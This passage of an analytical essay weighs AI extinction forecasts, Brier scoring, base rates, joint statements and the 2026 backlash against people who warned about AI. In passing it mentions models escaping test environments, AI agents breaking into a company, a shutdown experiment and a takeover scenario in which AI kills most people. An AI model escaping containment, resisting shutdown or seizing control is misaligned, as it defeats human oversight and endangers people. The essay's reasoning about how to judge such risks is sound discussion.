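The first answer comes from *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, and Hinton laughed as he gave it. The July 2025 figure is from dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Catastrophic harm includes extinction and other outcomes, so it must be at least as probable as extinction. Someone could consistently put catastrophic harm at 20% and extinction at 2%. People might also lose control of AI without dying. A newspaper that reports the probabilities of all these outcomes as Hinton's odds of doom makes his view look more settled than it is.

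Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that his estimate of 10% to 20% was "just gut", according to The Singju Post's transcript. Scribner reports that in August 2026 he told CNN such estimates were a "wild guess". He based his range partly on other people's. His friend Yann LeCun puts the risk below 1%, while Yudkowsky is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton considers both positions extreme and would bet on something in between. This approach is modest, but its result depends on whose opinions he compares, and one of the extreme positions may be right.

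Hinton and Yudkowsky differ partly because they are answering different questions. The book predicts what will happen if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, while Hinton's figure also covers futures in which nobody does. If there were a 20% chance that someone would, and a 95% chance that everyone would then die, the overall risk by this route would be 19%, which is within Hinton's range. Hinton explains his relatively low figure by saying that people are still the ones making AI and may find a way to build it so that it never wants to harm them. Yudkowsky's forecast excludes that possibility by assuming techniques like today's. But the two also disagree about how likely people are to find such a way, since by 2022 Yudkowsky was already close to certain that everyone would die.

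### Why nobody can grade an extinction forecast

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Christiano both did badly on the Olympiad question. Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% scored 0.71, and Christiano's forecast of 8% scored 0.85.

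A single score is weak evidence of skill, because an unlikely event can give a good forecaster a bad score. The average over many forecasts is much stronger evidence. Someone who makes ten forecasts at 90% and gets nine right averages 0.09. If only seven come true, the average is 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. If five come true, it is 0.41, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

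Extinction can happen only once, so there are no repeated outcomes over which to average a forecaster's score. A worse problem is that nobody can record a score after extinction. If the real risk were 15% and somebody could record the score in every possible future, an honest forecast of 15% would get an average penalty of 0.13 and a forecast of 0% would get 0.15, so the honest forecast would do better. But in the futures where people survive to do the grading, the penalty is 0.02 for the honest forecast, zero for a forecast of 0% and 0.90 for a forecast of 95%. The lowest forecast always gets the best score in those futures, however large the danger was, so Huang's 0% will have a perfect score as long as anyone is alive to grade it.

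Yudkowsky's conditional claim is a little easier to test. It will clearly have been wrong if someone builds a superintelligence with present methods and people are still alive long afterwards, but it can't be tested if nobody ever builds one.

### Missing base rates and Hinton's bus

Huang's complaint that the 10% has no basis in research is a good one. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from the base rate, which is how often similar houses catch fire. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no cases from which to calculate a base rate. Hinton agrees that people have never been in this situation and don't know how to estimate the probabilities.

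A base rate for AI catastrophe depends largely on which cases are treated as comparable. Suppose AI is compared with powerful new technologies, and a hundred of those have arrived without killing everyone. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened adds one imaginary case of each kind, which gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. But only survivors can make this count, so they will always find that no technology has killed everyone. Comparing AI with intelligent newcomers suggests a far higher figure, because the other human species that shared the Earth with ours have all disappeared, although researchers dispute why. This method can't support an estimate much more precise than Hinton's "well above 1% and well below 99%".

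Without a base rate, a probability can still express how strongly someone believes something, and people often act on such beliefs. According to Constantin, Hinton replies that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The comparison shows that a danger can be worth avoiding even when it probably won't happen, and that the exact number may not matter, because most people would also refuse the bus at 2%.

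The comparison doesn't show that 10% is right, however, because the passenger takes the figure as given. Staying off a bus may also mean only a ten-minute wait for the next one, whereas giving up advanced AI would mean losing benefits in healthcare and education that Hinton expects to be magnificent. Someone who would give up those benefits to avoid a 1% chance of extinction can agree with Hinton's conclusion without trusting his number, but someone who would do so only at 15% needs to know which end of his range is correct, which Hinton can't tell them.

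### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasts of AI's abilities are much easier to grade. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of forecasting world politics) underestimated progress the most. AI specialists came closer but also expected too little, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much.

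Todd includes his own mistakes. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, like one of the Millennium problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, a forecast that would get a Brier score of 0.86.

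On this evidence, Huang is wrong about the record of people who predict doom, at least on AI's abilities. The extinction scenario *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, and Todd says events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then. Todd had argued in 2025 that AI would advance quickly, so he has some stake in this verdict, but the test scores are public. Still, 18 months is a short period, and people have also expected too much of AI, as Yudkowsky did in his 2001 prediction.

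These results make the book's first premise, that AI can far surpass people, more credible. They are much weaker evidence about the other premises, because a forecaster can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about what it will do with its abilities. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. As with Hinton and the radiologists, AI's abilities grew much faster than its effects on the world. That is some reason to doubt forecasts that catastrophe will quickly follow new abilities, though an AI seeking control wouldn't have to wait for employers to adopt it.

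The superforecasters had earned their reputation on elections, wars and treaties, and their poor showing on AI suggests that a good track record may not carry over to a new subject. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises the same problem for AI programs, which now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Researchers still don't know how far that success declines on unusual ones. Extinction is about as unusual as a question can be, so even a perfect record of forecasting FrontierMath scores would justify only limited trust in someone's forecast of it.

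### What a signature adds

People who warn about AI often sign joint statements, but a signature shows only that someone accepts a claim, not why. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in 2023, says in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Gates both signed it. Yudkowsky had already published a much stronger view, so readers could have learned nothing new about what he thought from his signature.

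The sentence contains no premises for a reader to check and no probability, so people can sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 99%. Gates signed it, and wrote the same year that the future of AI was less grim than some people thought. The signatures are decent evidence that many informed people consider the risk worth serious effort, but they don't support Hinton's figure over Yudkowsky's, or either over Garfinkel's.

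The open letter of October 2026 is more specific. Its main demand is an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The body would also record cases where containment fails. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, adds that the signatories want AI companies to disconnect models from the internet by default if those models can hack. Hinton is the only one of the three speakers whom Constantin names as a signatory.

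A reader can assess some of this letter without counting names. For example, models have escaped from test environments, and an engineer can say whether cutting them off from the internet would have prevented it. The signatures help most with questions a reader can't answer, such as whether the proposed standards are technically feasible. Even on those questions, the 400 signatures aren't independent evidence, because many of the signatories will have read the same reports and one another's papers, and some may have signed because Hinton did. Their weight also depends on how many researchers refused, since 400 signatures would show broad agreement if the organisers approached 500 people but very little if they approached 50,000. A reader who has already allowed for Hinton's opinion would also be counting it twice by adding his signature.

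## The attacks on people who warned about AI in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, then little known outside the AI industry, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. He had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Duncan recounts that Coxon gave up his equity in the company by leaving two months before it vested.

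According to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, the post had 173 million views by 25 September. Much of the attention was due to timing. According to Fortune (2026), when Hinton left Google in May 2023, most people were simply astonished by AI, and data centres were not a political issue. American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon was addressing people who already disliked the industry.

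Coxon's best-known sentence was about what other people believe, so those people could confirm or deny it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed it within hours and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above one in ten. Senior scientists at rival companies also backed the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. This is good evidence that some insiders sincerely believe the warning, but weaker evidence that they are right. An anonymous staff survey could show how many believe it. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about the danger, which is a fair criticism of a policy proposal but doesn't bear on whether the danger is real.

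More than two dozen members of Congress called for action, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX (Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk) endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI. The Trump administration took the other side. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, and that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and its donors have funded a good deal of AI safety work. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

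Many of the attacks targeted particular people. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an official effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy, and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes another to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". Scribner notes that Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist. Even if he had, that would not show whether his company's models are dangerous.

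### Johnston's analysis of the backlash

Tyler Johnston, writing for the newsletter Model Republic, tried to find out who was behind the backlash. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law could take the place of new regulation. Most of these ideas were old, but Johnston found that posts about each one spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

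He concluded that much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and their political operatives. These included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two industry-affiliated advocacy groups, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this advocacy. He also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who regard fears about AI as industry hype.

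The analysis shows which arguments were circulating and which well-connected accounts repeated them. It can't show what share of the backlash came from the industry, because Johnston chose the accounts for their part in the backlash. The spikes in attacks on AI safety are also hard to interpret without knowing how much posting about AI rose overall. If both rose tenfold in the same week, attacks made up no larger a share of the posts than before. Many people posting at once doesn't prove that anyone coordinated them, since they had all just read the same resignation letter. Shared drafts or payments would be much better evidence of coordination.

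His categories also mix personal attacks, such as calling people a cult, with ordinary policy arguments, such as the claim that liability law is enough. That claim deserves an answer whoever pays to promote it.

Johnston has a side in this dispute. His profile on Manifund, a fundraising site, lists him as the founder of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns for responsible development. It also lists earlier jobs at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, which work on animal welfare and meat alternatives, and farm animals are a favourite cause of effective altruists. The Midas Project refuses contributions from the companies it monitors and their leaders, which removes one conflict of interest, but Johnston would still benefit if readers came to distrust the industry. His stake is a reason to check how he chose his keywords and accounts, but it has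 no bearing on who funds Leading the Future, which other people can look up.

He also acknowledges that many well-funded groups on his own side are working hard to spread the message about AI risk, and that they deserve scepticism too. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had described one such effort, a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area about how to persuade the public that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. One of the panellists was Jeffrey Ladish, a co-author of the Palisade shutdown experiment.

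### Attacks on lifestyle and community

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine that governments had ignored aviation engineers and paid "oddball drone bloggers" to study the danger of superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The joke's serious point is that regulators should listen to people with relevant experience and start with realistic risks. But the comparison works only if an AI takeover is about as unlikely as dogs growing thumbs, which is the point in dispute. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company two months earlier. Greenwood also mentions the bloggers' "creative facial hair", which is irrelevant to the argument.

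Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, makes a more political attack. He compares effective altruists to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard, a small group that claims a special right to decide everyone's future, and he mentions their concern for the welfare of shrimp. A voter might well worry that a few rich donors have so much influence over AI policy. But even if effective altruists are wrong about shrimp, their claims about neural networks could still be right.

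The charge of cultishness also comes from people who aren't pushing for AI to advance faster. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, applies it to the belief that superintelligence is close, whether held by people who are frightened or by people selling shares. Her main example is SpaceX, whose pitch to investors depends heavily on that belief.

Duncan wrote the longest of these accounts. He describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly five hundred people sang and listened to readings as the chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest point the organiser told them, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The scene is evidence that these people mean what they say. But people who grieve together over a forecast may find it harder to give up, so the agreement of five hundred of them is much weaker evidence for it than five hundred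 separate opinions would be.

Many readers objected that the whole essay was an ad hominem. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) answers by separating two claims that he thinks the movement makes. The first is that its members are the people to trust with keeping AI safe. Anyone who asks for a position of trust invites questions about their past, and Duncan calls this "a reference check". The second is that AI is very likely to kill everyone, and he agrees that this claim has to be argued on its merits.

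This distinction is sound, and it helps show which facts about people's private lives matter. Duncan reports that a training organisation at the centre of the community admitted that it had lent legitimacy to a man accused of abusing two former partners and had failed to respond adequately. That is relevant if the organisation or the people who ran it ask to design safeguards for others. It is much less relevant to someone who only attended the same parties, and it has nothing to do with Hinton or Gates, who made their careers elsewhere.

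Researchers' sexual relationships are relevant only when they create a conflict of interest, however many partners someone has. Duncan asks who is checking whom if a company's safety researcher is sleeping with someone at the "independent" evaluator. He supports the worry with a rough calculation. An engineer who works closely with 150 people at each of four jobs has 600 colleagues, and if each of them has 600 more, the engineer is two steps from 360,000 people, about the size of the Bay Area's engineering workforce. Duncan admits that the calculation ignores overlap, so it exaggerates how many people anyone can reach and understates how closely a small group is connected. The remedy is for evaluators to disclose such relationships and keep the people involved away from the evaluation.

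Duncan keeps his promise to argue about the extinction claim itself. He says that estimates like Hubinger's have no base rate behind them and calls them "vibes with a percent sign". He puts extinction by AI in the same category as a planet-killing asteroid, which deserves somebody's attention but is too improbable to build a policy agenda around. But astronomers have a base rate for asteroids, because they can count craters and track orbits. If nobody has anything similar for AI, Duncan's "improbable" is as much a guess as Hubinger's one in ten. His better point is that people who correctly predict a technology's power can be wrong about its effects. He writes that plenty of people in 1995 expected the internet to be enormous, and that some of them also expected it to bring a golden age of informed democracy.

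### Whether Pinker attacked people or ideas

The dispute between Pinker and Alexander began over conduct. On 20 September, Alexander accused Pinker of making or helping to spread claims that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Pinker replied that he had never criticised Alexander or called him names, and that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

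Both statements could be accurate. Alexander wrote "we", meaning people who fear AI, and included posts by others that Pinker had shared. Pinker's denial covers what he has said about Alexander himself. The posts are public, so readers can check whether the accusation is true.

Pinker was judging an idea when he called most doom scenarios "preposterous", and he has given his reasons in his argument about what intelligence is. The remark about men is an example of the genetic fallacy. Even if men are more inclined to fear AI, the truth of a man's premise about how training works doesn't depend on his sex. The remark about lifestyles could matter only to a reader deciding whether to take someone's word, and only if how that person lives is linked to how well they judge AI.

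Alexander didn't keep to ideas either. In October he answered Pinker's arguments, then called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wrote that he would enjoy reading it aloud to Pinker on a stage, asking "Really?" after every sentence. Pinker used the taunt as a heading in November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens by quoting the end of *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker adds that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that the authors' most likely year was then six weeks away. But the killing in the quoted passage happens in mid-2030, so the end of 2027 will not test that prediction. Quoting the passage may make the forecast sound silly, but it doesn't show which step in the forecast is wrong.

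### The charge that warnings are marketing

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Musk called Coxon's post a "psy-op" (deliberate psychological manipulation). LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, explains how such a story could make AI companies money. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone sounds powerful enough to replace a workforce, so the warning advertises the product. It could also persuade governments to pass rules that large companies can afford and new competitors can't. And it helps American companies argue for defence contracts by saying that China will otherwise build dangerous AI first.

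The claim that AI-risk warnings are marketing is a theory about why people give them. If it is right, the warnings should come mainly from people with something to sell, require little sacrifice from them, and lead to proposals their companies can accept.

| Observation | If the warnings are marketing | If the speakers are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies warn of disaster and go on building | Expected | Possible, if each thinks a rival would build it anyway |
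| Coxon gave up his equity | Surprising | Unsurprising |
| AI shares fell during the September warnings | Surprising | Unsurprising |
| Hinton warned after leaving Google | Surprising | Unsurprising |
| Yudkowsky asks for a worldwide halt to large training runs | Very surprising | Unsurprising |

The theory that the warnings were advertising is most plausible for the companies' leaders. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when the row broke out, and investors may like to hear that its product is powerful. But Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, acknowledges that AI shares had fallen amid the warnings, so they weren't working very well as advertising that week.

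This accusation fits Hinton and Yudkowsky badly, since neither runs an AI company. Established companies might welcome Hinton's proposal for independent evaluators, but he would gain little from it himself. The halt Yudkowsky wants would stop those companies along with their rivals. He and others were also worrying about superintelligence long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so those companies can't have invented the fear to sell their products. They may still have found it useful, since a company can repeat a sincere person's warning for its own reasons without that person's knowledge or approval.

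The marketing charge is also hard to reconcile with the charge of cultishness, since some critics say the warners believe too fervently and others say they don't believe at all. Each group of critics could be right about different people. But anyone who makes both charges against Coxon would have to explain why he gave up so much to say something he didn't believe.

LaBossiere suspects that the warnings are a rhetorical move, but he allows that the industry's insiders may be lying, may be right, or may sincerely believe something false. Even a liar might be telling what he calls "a true lie", if AI is dangerous and the liar thinks it isn't. He compares the companies to a neighbour who insists that a project in his house could blow up the street. If nobody knows that the neighbour is wrong, the other residents have good reason to stop him. The neighbour might say, as AI companies do, that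 someone else would build it if he didn't. LaBossiere replies that people could stop everybody, as they have tried to do with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. So although he starts by distrusting the companies, he ends up close to Yudkowsky's policy.

### The critics' own interests

These tests apply to people who attack the warnings as well as to those who give them. Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to armies and governments. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups. Musk runs a company that builds advanced AI, and he called Coxon's post a psy-op in the same month he endorsed pacing AI development. Their reassurance is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe, just as an AI company's warning is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

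Money from the industry also goes to both sides. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the top backers of Leading the Future, which opposes much AI regulation, and that a newer advocacy group would probably draw funds from Anthropic's executives and employees. Some companies would gain from strict rules and others would lose, so the industry as a whole can't simply be said to want people frightened or calm. A theory that explains every statement by the speaker's money can explain a warning and its denial equally well, so it can't help anyone decide between them.

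### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

Lennard thinks it hardly matters whether the heads of AI companies believe what they say. She argues that talk of extinction is convenient for them because it draws attention away from the harm that AI and data centres do now. According to LaBossiere, such harms include theft, privacy violations, bias, the exploitation of workers and environmental damage.

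Extinction could be likely even if all these harms are serious. The charge of distraction is about priorities, so it can't show that a warning is false. But whether the charge is fair depends partly on whether the warning is true. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of eight million deaths. Someone who accepts that figure, and thinks a law could reduce it, will find it hard to call the subject a distraction. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion gets an average of eight deaths, and may prefer to spend the time on data centres. People who make the charge often assume that the probability is tiny, and they need to argue for that assumption separately.

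Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in schools was growing. That may explain some of what they said in September, but it can't explain why hundreds of researchers and executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, before there was much opposition to deflect.

The charge also includes a claim about attention, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The paper reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, people were more concerned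 about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It doesn't show what happens in a legislature, where a committee has limited time and one bill can displace another. A few headlines are also much less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's post. Fortune's account suggests that the two concerns may even have reinforced each other in 2026, since anger about data centres made people more willing to listen to Coxon.

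Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics in turn call the administration's attacks on effective altruism a distraction from growing public concern about AI. That may well be true, but it would not show that effective altruists are right about AI.

### How personal attacks affect readers

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes et al., 2018) reports two experiments, the first with 439 college students and the second with 199 other adults. Participants read scientific claims, each paired with an attack on its evidence, on the scientist who made it, or on both, and rated their attitudes towards the claims. Attacks on the scientist could lower people's opinion of a claim about as much as attacks on the evidence did. An allegation of a conflict of interest could lower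 it as much as an allegation of fraud.

Some of that discounting was fair, since the participants had only the scientist's word to go on. But the word of a scientist with a conflict of interest should usually count for more than the word of one who has committed fraud. In the earlier worked example, the word of a speaker with a stake in the claim raised its probability from 20% to 27%, while the word of someone who would say the same thing whether or not it was true would leave it at 20%. An experiment of this size could easily miss a difference that small.

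The comparison with attacks on evidence is more worrying. A study no longer supports its conclusion if a critic shows that its data are bad, but if the critic shows only that the scientist owns shares, the data may be perfectly good and someone still has to check them. On these results, an allegation about money may work as well as finding a flaw in a warning, and it takes less work, so a political operative who wants to discredit the warning has little reason to look for a flaw.

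### Funding and fair discounts

Doctors are a useful test because they can judge much of the evidence themselves. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent 503 American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named as funder a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a US government agency), or no one.

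| Comparison | Odds ratio for willingness to prescribe | If 50% were willing in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| High rigour against medium | 3.07 | 75% |
| Low rigour against medium | 0.64 | 39% |
| Company funding against none stated | 0.68 | 40% |
| Company funding against NIH funding | 0.52 | 34% |

The last column only illustrates what the ratios mean. The doctors noticed rigour and gave it a lot of weight, as they should have. But naming a drug company as the funder counted against a trial about as much as a drop from medium to low rigour, and it counted against the most rigorous trials as much as against the weakest. Jeffrey Drazen, then the editor of the journal that published the study, argued in an accompanying editorial that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data.

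Drazen would be right if a summary told the doctors everything that mattered, because knowing the funder would then add nothing. But summaries leave a lot out. A company may have compared its drug with a weak rival, or run several trials and published only the best. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, Lundh and colleagues (2017) looked for the effect of such choices by combining the findings of earlier papers that compared company-sponsored drug and device studies with others. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Yet they did no worse on the standard quality checks, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment.

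So a reader who applied the usual checks would have missed whatever caused the difference, and the doctors' extra suspicion was at least partly fair. How much suspicion is fair depends on that cause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and an independent trial gives a favourable result for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of independent trials are then favourable, and a drug with a favourable result is 80% likely to work. Company trials are favourable 27% more often, or in 63.5% of cases. If the whole excess comes from useless drugs that the company has made look good, a drug with a favourable company trial is only 63% likely to work. If companies instead choose better drugs to test, and run their trials just as honestly, it is 91% likely to work. The same gap could therefore justify trusting company trials either less or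 more than independent ones.

Nobody can yet estimate, even roughly, how much financial interest skews claims about AI risk. Medicine has thousands of trials with known funders and results, but extinction forecasts have no results to compare. The nearest equivalent would be to compare safety evaluations that AI developers paid for with others of the same models that they did not, and count how often each kind reported a serious problem. Until someone does this, a reader who gives MIRI's word half the weight because alarm about AI helps it raise money, or Huang's because he sells chips, is guessing at the size of the correction. That reader should at least apply the same rule to both.

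Hoes and Gilardi varied what the headlines said about AI but didn't vary the speaker. An experiment on the speaker could show the same warning to four groups, attributed either to Hinton or to an unnamed engineer, and either alone or with its premises and evidence. People who give a speaker's credentials fair weight would trust Hinton more when the warning came alone, but the gap should shrink once they could examine the reasons. If the gap stayed the same size, participants would still be judging the speaker even though the premises and evidence gave them a better basis for judgment.
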